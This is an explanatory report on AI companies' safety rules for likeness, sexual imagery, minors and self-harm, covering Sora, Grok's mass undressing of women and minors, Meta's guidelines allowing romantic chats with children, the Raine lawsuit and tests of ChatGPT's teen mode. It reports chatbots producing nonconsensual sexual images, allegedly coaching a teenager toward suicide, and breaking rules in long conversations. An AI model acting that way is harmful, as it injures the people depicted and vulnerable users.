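Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published with the model on 30 September, describes a system that blocks videos of real people unless they have opted in. To opt in, a user records a "cameo", a short video of their face and voice, and decides who else may use it. OpenAI also said it would not support text prompts for videos of public figures. On hostile test prompts, its filters blocked 98.4% of nude or sexual videos that used someone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable ones.

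The opt-in rule didn't protect the dead. Users of the Sora app made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain, and of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing from the police. King's daughter Bernice and Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop. OpenAI blocked videos of King on 16 October, after his estate complained, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The company still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but agreed that estates should have the final say. In California, heirs already own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death.

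The opt-in rule also failed to protect some living people. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users had generated footage of him although he had never opted in. He went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, which said that OpenAI apologised and promised to strengthen its safeguards, as reported in TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The rule was right in this case, but OpenAI failed to enforce it.

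OpenAI at first expected the owners of copyrighted characters to opt out of their use. Cartoon Brew reported that studios and talent agencies told their clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. Within days, in *Sora update #1*, Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid a character's use altogether. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

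OpenAI's defaults therefore varied a great deal within a single year:

| Subject | Default at launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures in DALL·E images | Blocked | Replaced by the GPT-4o rule |
| Adult public figures in GPT-4o images | Allowed unless they opt out | None described at launch, though OpenAI promised to review the rule |
| Living people in Sora 2 videos | Blocked unless they opt in | Same rule, with stronger safeguards |
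| Dead public figures in Sora 2 videos | Allowed in practice | Estates can object |
| Copyrighted characters in Sora 2 videos | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Altman promises owners control closer to opt-in |

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) noted that the company had cracked down on videos of public figures only after families and an actors' union protested. But those complaints don't seem to explain the closure. Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, and OpenAI told Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), that the research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

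In April 2026 OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.0 could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The standard mode generated forbidden images in 22.0% of attempts, and the filters caught 96.1% of those. A slower mode that reasons before drawing generated them in only 6.7% of attempts, because OpenAI had trained it to turn bad requests into safe pictures, but the filters caught a smaller share, 87.5%. After filtering, about 99% of attempts in each mode ended safely.

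### Grok's "spicy" mode

xAI released an image and video tool called Grok Imagine in August 2025. Users typed a description, chose one of the resulting pictures and turned it into a short video with one of four presets: custom, normal, fun or spicy. A reporter for The Verge tried it in the first week by asking for Taylor Swift at the Coachella music festival. The reporter picked a picture of Swift in a skirt and halter top and selected "spicy". In the video, Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong. The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) stressed that this was the reporter's first attempt and that the prompt had not mentioned nudity.

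Some safeguards worked. The picture generator returned blank squares when the reporter asked for nudes, and the video tool added only ordinary movement to realistic pictures of children, even on the "spicy" setting. But the age check consisted only of entering a year of birth, and nothing prevented the tool from undressing a celebrity it had just drawn. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but a $30 subscription included a menu option that could do this.

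The larger problem began when xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, the date given in Virginia's later lawsuit. Anyone on X could now ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, and Grok would publish the result. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days beginning that day, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

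Many users asked Grok to remove women's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Some of the women were influencers or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. One of them wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself. Indicator documented requests plainly meant to degrade. Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a prompt to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

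Nudifying software had existed for years, but users had to find a specialised website or app. Grok's editing tool was built into a large social network and posted its pictures publicly, where the woman shown and anyone who knew her could see them. Conger and colleagues compared Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual images that hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more items in a few days, although a picture of someone in a bikini is usually less severe than a pornographic video.

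### How analysts estimated the number of images

Three groups analysed Grok's public posts separately.

| Analysis | Dates | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
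| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images from the nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of the images that Grok had posted on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The sample of 20,000 contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and CCDH scaled up the result to the 4.6 million images posted in those 11 days.

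The most widely quoted figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, comes from the same calculation. CCDH identified 101 such images in its sample, so the estimate is

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The sample was large enough to measure something that appeared in 65% of images, but an estimate based on 101 cases is much less precise. By the usual statistical rule, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Mistakes in judging age could matter more. If the analysis wrongly labelled one image in 1,000 as showing a sexualised child, those errors would account for about 20 of the 101 cases. It could also have missed some children who looked older.

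CCDH's definition was also broad. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Nudity wasn't required. The person also didn't have to be real or to have been shown without consent, so some of the 3 million images may show imaginary women, or users who edited photographs of themselves. Not every image of a child in swimwear meets the legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which presents CCDH's estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image of a child was CSAM.

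In other respects the estimates are too low, because they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and leave out pictures people made privately in its app or on its website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet, had found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with the standalone app.

Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH for that reason can still rely on the other two analyses. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. In the same study, a Google model classified 2% of all images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is higher than CCDH's share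 for children, about 0.5%, because it includes images that weren't sexual. The exact totals are uncertain, but sexualised images were clearly a large part of what Grok posted, and probably the majority.

### xAI's restrictions and whether they worked

Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out on 2 January that Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke xAI's policy against sexualising children. X responded the next day by warning users that they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences for illegal prompts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the statement contained no apology for what Grok could do.

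On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. This sharply cut the number of pictures, but paying for an account doesn't make a user more likely to have someone's consent. On 14 January, according to DW, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. X also said it would block some images by location. TechSpot passed on reports that users could easily get around the new limits.

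The measures had an effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The change seems to have begun before X announced it, since *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported refusals earlier on the 14th. Some demand may also have faded as the trend passed. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

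The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images than on X. The public could no longer see most of the output, but someone could still make a picture privately and send it to the victim's classmates or employer.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, describes how nine reporters tested Grok after X announced its January limits. Grok still sometimes sexualised people in photographs after the reporters had said that the subjects did not consent. It even edited photographs after a reporter had described the subjects as victims of abuse, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. A test by nine people can't show how often this happened in ordinary use. But software usually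 has to guess whether someone has consented, and in these cases the user had told it. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests, according to a summary of the Reuters test in Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026).

Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of well-known women in June, according to a WIRED investigation reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones, but xAI again acted after journalists had found the material, removing the links that WIRED had uncovered.

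In November 2026 xAI defended its record, calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and saying that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place in Grok either. It blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and was still testing and adjusting them. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

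The users who made the requests share the blame, and some may have committed crimes, but the "bad actors" defence is strongest when abuse is rare or takes some skill. In January, sexualised pictures made up around half or more of Grok's public output in two of the three analyses, and most of the requests described in the press were simple instructions. The Verge's reporter had obtained a topless video of Swift five months earlier without trying to trick the system, so xAI had warning before it opened the editing tool to everyone.

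### Investigations, bans and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Authorities in Britain, France, India, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded takedowns or restricted access, according to Privacy International's May 2026 review, *Collateral Damage*. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was examining whether X had broken its duties under online safety law.

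European data protection authorities instead treated the pictures as a possible misuse of personal data, because Grok had processed photographs of identifiable people to make them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead data protection regulator in the European Union, began examining whether the company had a lawful basis for processing the photographs, had built data protection into the product and had assessed the risks beforehand. Data protection law suits the problem well because it covers anyone whose data a company processes, including a woman who has never used Grok.

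The European Commission opened a separate case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have assessed it. The case was still open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission could still reject that argument.

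The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which undress people in ordinary photographs, took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce its existing ones. A specific ban could still help, because regulators wouldn't have to argue about whether a chatbot counts as part of a social network. But the ban will be harder to apply to general-purpose image generators, since undressing people is only one of many things they can do.

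In the United States, three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March 2026, and the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the states' claims. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, makes the race argument in his suit, alleging that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product. He also alleges that X misled the public in January about its new limits, because people could still make the images on Grok's app and website. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, who likewise called the lack of safeguards a feature that the companies had promoted.

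Courts had not ruled on the two states' allegations by early December. Journalists and researchers had already established that the January limits did not cover the app and website, but whether X deceived anyone depends on what it promised and what people understood. It is harder to prove whether xAI removed safeguards on purpose. Both lawsuits rely heavily on press investigations, so they add legal weight to the earlier reporting but little independent evidence.

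Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the alleged violations and an order barring further ones. It alleges that the companies misrepresented how well they protected consumers from exposure to harmful images. That claim fits people who saw the images more easily than the women pictured, who may never have been customers. California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, but Barmann found no public update by late November.

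### Loosening and missing safeguards

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can loosen its image rules without a flood of sexual deepfakes. It dropped its block on public figures and relaxed its rules on symbols, violence and physical traits, and none of the reports about its tools describes anything like the deepfakes Grok produced in January. The comparison is limited, however, because researchers could count the pictures Grok published, but outsiders can't sample those ChatGPT delivers in private conversations. Reuters' test, in which ChatGPT declined similar requests, is better evidence than the lack of such reports.

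xAI's written rules also banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children, so they don't explain the difference. In its complaint, Virginia criticises xAI for telling Grok to "assume good intent", but OpenAI's Model Spec contains similar advice about ambiguous requests. That advice is often sensible for a question about chemistry, but it is dangerous for a request involving a stranger's photograph unless something else checks the picture, as OpenAI's filters do. OpenAI also tuned its classifier to treat faces of borderline age as children's, whereas xAI, according to Virginia, told Grok that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

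But allowing some nudity makes the remaining ban on naked pictures of real people harder to enforce. Suppose, using invented figures, that one filter recognises 97% of naked pictures, another recognises 90% of real people, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that bans all nudity needs only the first filter, and misses 3 in every 100 attempts to undress a real person. A company that allows nudity for imaginary people needs both filters to work, which happens in 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%, of cases, so it misses about 13 in 100. With equally good filters, the permissive company would let through about four times as many abusive pictures.

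A ban on all nudity also blocks lawful pictures of imaginary adults that harm nobody. xAI could have allowed those pictures and still barred Grok from undressing the person in any uploaded photograph. That rule wouldn't have stopped the Taylor Swift video, which started from a text prompt, but it would have covered the typical request of January 2026. The number of such images on X fell sharply within two weeks, which suggests that xAI could have put a similar safeguard in place before the launch.

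Releasing a product first and correcting mistakes after complaints works best for people who can get a company to respond. Sora's safeguards still left people to defend themselves. OpenAI required consent from living people, but Sora still generated Cranston's likeness, and OpenAI gave the dead no such protection until their families objected. King's estate obtained a block in under three weeks, and Cranston had a union and agents to negotiate for him. Most of the women whose pictures Grok edited had no comparable representatives, and X's first public response to them was a warning to users.

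The correction argument fits OpenAI's changes on satire, history lessons and physical traits, where the old filters had blocked many harmless pictures. It fits Grok's "spicy" mode poorly, because undressing someone without their consent is harmful and a model that refuses to do it isn't being overcautious. A company correcting its mistakes would also be expected to tighten its rules on its own evidence, but OpenAI changed Sora's rules after protests from families, studios and a union, and xAI restricted Grok after a global backlash. OpenAI had, however, put filters against sexual deepfakes in place before it released the tools.

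## Chatbot rules for minors and people in distress

Grok's pictures mostly hurt people who hadn't asked it for anything, but when a chatbot talks to a child or someone thinking about suicide, the user is the one at risk, and a company can't easily argue that this user should decide what is safe. Two cases have shaped the debate. Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide accuse OpenAI of relaxing its self-harm rules before his death. Both companies have since tightened their rules for teenagers, but several of OpenAI's new protections failed in tests published in October 2026.

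### Meta's internal guidelines

The Reuters report *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, by Jeff Horwitz (14 August 2025), described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out which answers staff should treat as acceptable from Meta AI, the company's assistant, and from the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It ran to more than 200 pages, according to The Decoder (2025). Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

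Under these standards, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The acceptable examples included describing an eight-year-old as a "work of art" and calling the child's body a "treasure". But Meta did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A model would struggle to learn that limit from examples that praised a child's body, and the age cutoff seems to have left teenagers with less protection than younger children.

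Meta's rules also barred hate speech, encouragement to break the law, and definitive legal, medical or financial advice. But the exceptions were wide enough to let a chatbot generate false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people", according to Global News, which carried the Reuters report. Meta was more careful with images than xAI later was. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the chatbot could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

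Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of this material. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. The difference could matter in court, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and that protection may not cover what a chatbot writes.

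Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, which it called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It also admitted enforcing those policies inconsistently.

These passages are hard to explain as an isolated error. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that hypothetical chats with children appeared repeatedly in the document. Several departments had approved it, and although reviewers could have missed a few lines in 200 pages, they were less likely to miss a recurring subject. Even if the passages were mistakes, Meta's review process failed to catch them.

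The document is evidence of a low standard but not of a loosening, since nothing public shows that Meta had stricter rules before it. The correction argument can't explain the passages on children. Competition for young users' attention might explain them, but the published passages don't include Meta's reasons. The Decoder linked the rules to Meta's efforts to answer complaints about "woke AI", which included hiring a right-wing activist. Those efforts may help explain why Meta tolerated the passage on race, but the hire can't have shaped the standards because staff had already approved them.

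### Inquiries and Meta's limits for teenagers

The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), a Missouri Republican, told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for Congress. He complained that Meta had retracted the rules "only after this alarming content came to light". Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots.

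On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned that they would hold Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies accountable for harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on young users. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it can use what it learns in later cases.

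Besides deleting the passages, Meta said by the end of August that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or hold romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it said it would suspend their access to AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls, though they could still use the ordinary assistant. Like xAI and OpenAI in the disputes over images, Meta tightened its rules only after outsiders had exposed the problem.

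### Whether OpenAI relaxed its self-harm rules

Adam Raine, a student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, after long conversations with the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. From the start, the parents alleged that Altman had moved up the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

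In October the family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) added a claim about two changes to OpenAI's written rules, which Futurism summarised as a repeated relaxation of the guardrails on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's guidelines of July 2022 told the model to refuse such conversations with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but also "must not encourage or enable self-harm", according to TIME. In February 2025, the family says, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

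Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The lawyers support this with figures on Adam's use. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language. By March he had about 200 a day and the share was 11%, so the number of such chats rose from fewer than one a day to about 22.

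The rise followed the February change, but that is weak evidence that the change caused it. A teenager whose condition was getting worse might well have written more, and more darkly, under either set of rules. The date of a new Model Spec also doesn't show when ChatGPT began to follow it, since the document can be published months before the models act on it. The May 2024 change can't explain a rise in early 2025, because it was in place before Adam started using ChatGPT.

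OpenAI at first declined to discuss the specifics of the amended claims and said it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safety measures. The family has asked for a jury trial, where it would have to prove its account.

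The family is right that the written rules became less strict, because OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse with an instruction to stay in the conversation. But the most serious allegation is that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. OpenAI's rules prohibited encouraging self-harm throughout this period, so if ChatGPT did what the family alleges, it broke the 2025 rules as well as the 2022 ones. The looser wording would then matter mainly because it allowed conversations to continue long enough for the model's training to fail. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

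OpenAI's motive is also uncertain. It may have told its model to stay in the conversation to increase engagement, or to follow the practice of crisis counsellors, who stay on the line with callers. Internal records from early 2024 might show which concern drove the change, and courts seem willing to let such cases proceed far enough for those records to be disclosed. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, the judge allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government.

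### Refusing or staying in the conversation

The Raines want OpenAI to end a conversation automatically when the user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. A chatbot that stops can't reveal a method or become a suicidal teenager's only confidant. An outsider can also easily check whether the chatbot followed this rule, whereas judging whether it was "supportive" requires reading the whole exchange.

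Requiring chatbots to refuse users in distress would cut off many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It separately estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, so if those shares stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week would be in the first group and 700,000 in the second. Some would call a friend instead, but others may have turned to a chatbot because they felt they had nobody to call, and a refusal could confirm that feeling. A strict filter would also block pupils writing about *Romeo and Juliet* and parents worried about a child.

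Edelson called OpenAI's guidance contradictory because it told the model to keep talking without enabling self-harm. A model can do both in a single reply by declining to discuss methods, asking whether the user is safe and giving a crisis line number. The two goals conflict over many replies, because each one is another chance for the model to make a mistake and for the user to grow more dependent on it.

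OpenAI's own tests suggest how quickly mistakes could add up. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it put into ChatGPT on 6 August, the company ran long simulated conversations in which the "user" tried to draw out unsafe answers about self-harm. The previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, kept to the rules in 96.7% of its replies. The new GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90.1%. If mistakes occurred independently, the chance of getting through 20 replies without one would be

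0.967²⁰ ≈ 51% for the old model, and 0.901²⁰ ≈ 12% for the new one.

OpenAI released the new model despite a statistically significant decline on its test with simulated users. It designed those users to be difficult, and mistakes in real use probably cluster in a few bad conversations. OpenAI found no rise in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real traffic. Even so, a model that seems safe one answer at a time can be unsafe for someone who talks to it for hours.

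Meta and OpenAI have answered the dilemma differently. Meta's chatbots are supposed to decline these subjects with teenagers and point them to expert help. OpenAI kept its models in the conversation and tried to improve what they do there. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5, and OpenAI published scores from before and after on difficult conversations:

| Subject | Acceptable answers, August 2025 | Acceptable answers, October 2025 |
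|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The gains on the first two subjects are very large, but OpenAI builds such tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, so almost any retrained model would look better. Clinicians and other experts who compared answers by hand found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Responses about self-harm, the subject of the Raine case, improved least in the table, partly because they had the least room to improve.

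The August version of GPT-5 had also done badly in an outside test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that counted Grok's images, sent 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52, according to Futurism, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5 also agreed to help with a fictional suicide note addressed to the user's parents, which GPT-4o refused to write. This illustrates a weakness of safe completion, because a fictional note may look harmless as text when the danger depends on who is asking for it. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October improvements.

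### Separate rules for teenagers

OpenAI's main response since then has been to treat teenagers as a separate group. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on 18 December, commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", encouraging offline relationships, being open about what teenagers can expect, and treating them neither as adults nor with condescension. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. For users aged 13 to 17, the model should take extra care with suicide, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

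These rules work only if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. Its age prediction model estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, the hours of use, the topics of conversation and the age the user has stated. OpenAI promised to apply the under-18 settings whenever it was unsure, and to let adults prove their age. It therefore accepted that it would sometimes treat adults as minors, as it had with uploaded photographs. Age prediction was also a condition for OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults.

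On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers that it switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. It also updated the teen section of the Model Spec. Under the updated section, the model should not suggest to a teenager that it has feelings for them, claim to be conscious or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. Parents who link their account to their child's can block access at set times and receive alerts about dangerous conversations. OpenAI extended those alerts to eating disorders, but parents still can't read the conversations.

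In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) called the launch an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot harms people and can remove the harmful features at will. This argument isn't persuasive for graphic violence or sexual content, because a limit that suits a 13-year-old may be unnecessary for an adult. It is stronger for emotional attachment, because adults in distress can also come to depend on a chatbot that talks as if it cares about them. OpenAI partly accepts this point. It trains its newest models not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, but applies its stricter limits only to teenagers.

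Legislators have also begun to set minimum standards. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law took effect in January 2026 and adds duties towards minors. Operators must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

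Besides the companion chatbot law it enacted, California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, worried that it could amount to a ban on minors' use of such products. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. The extra duties in California's law apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that is poor at recognising teenagers may have fewer legal obligations to them.

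### How well the protections work

The most thorough outside test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

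| What OpenAI promised | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No sexual roleplay with teenagers | ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay |
| Support for teenagers in crisis | It missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made |
| Alerts to parents about dangerous chats | No alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |
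| No friend-like behaviour or claims to have feelings | It still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person |
| Teen settings for accounts that seem to belong to minors | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even after the user claimed to be 13 |

ChatGPT also fell below the 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking, but it still used other phrases that invited users to stay, including in conversations about a crisis.

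The failed alerts are the most worrying result for families, because a parent who expects a warning may assume that no alert means the child is safe. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about hurting herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Using another account, a tester wrote that she needed to make a plan to end her life, and this didn't trigger an alert either. Fowler works with the institute, so his account adds detail to its findings but doesn't independently confirm them.

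Testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single message. Relying on history is reasonable when messages are ambiguous. Teenagers joke, write fiction and quote song lyrics, and reporting every dark sentence would flood parents with false alarms and lead their children to confide elsewhere. But a plain statement of suicidal intent is unambiguous, and a teenager in crisis may have opened the account that day.

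OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work. The objection is reasonable if the safeguards need weeks of ordinary use, because adults posing as teenagers on new accounts don't behave as real teenagers do. That might also explain why age prediction, which relies partly on patterns of use, never moved the accounts registered to adults to the stricter settings. It doesn't explain why nothing happened after testers gave their age as 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI had promised to choose the stricter settings when it was unsure of a user's age, and a stated age of 13 was an obvious reason to be unsure.

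The institute's claim that some protections got worse with the new teen mode is harder to assess. It treated the launch as a natural experiment, running the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after. But the earlier tests took place in July and early August, and on 6 August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.6, whose self-harm score had fallen in long conversations. Some of the decline may therefore have come from the new model instead of the teen settings. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the product, but it makes little difference to a parent, because the tests measured what a teenager would have encountered in September. The institute also takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

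OpenAI published its own under-18 tests for the first time in August 2026, again using difficult cases. The scores are the share of answers that kept to its rules for teenagers:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
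| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

Even after large gains, the new models broke the rules in almost one in five of the difficult conversations about eating disorders. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from the older models, which is odd for a 17-point increase and may mean the test set was small. Both new models scored slightly lower than the old one on emotional reliance, the behaviour OpenAI promised to reduce with the August launch.

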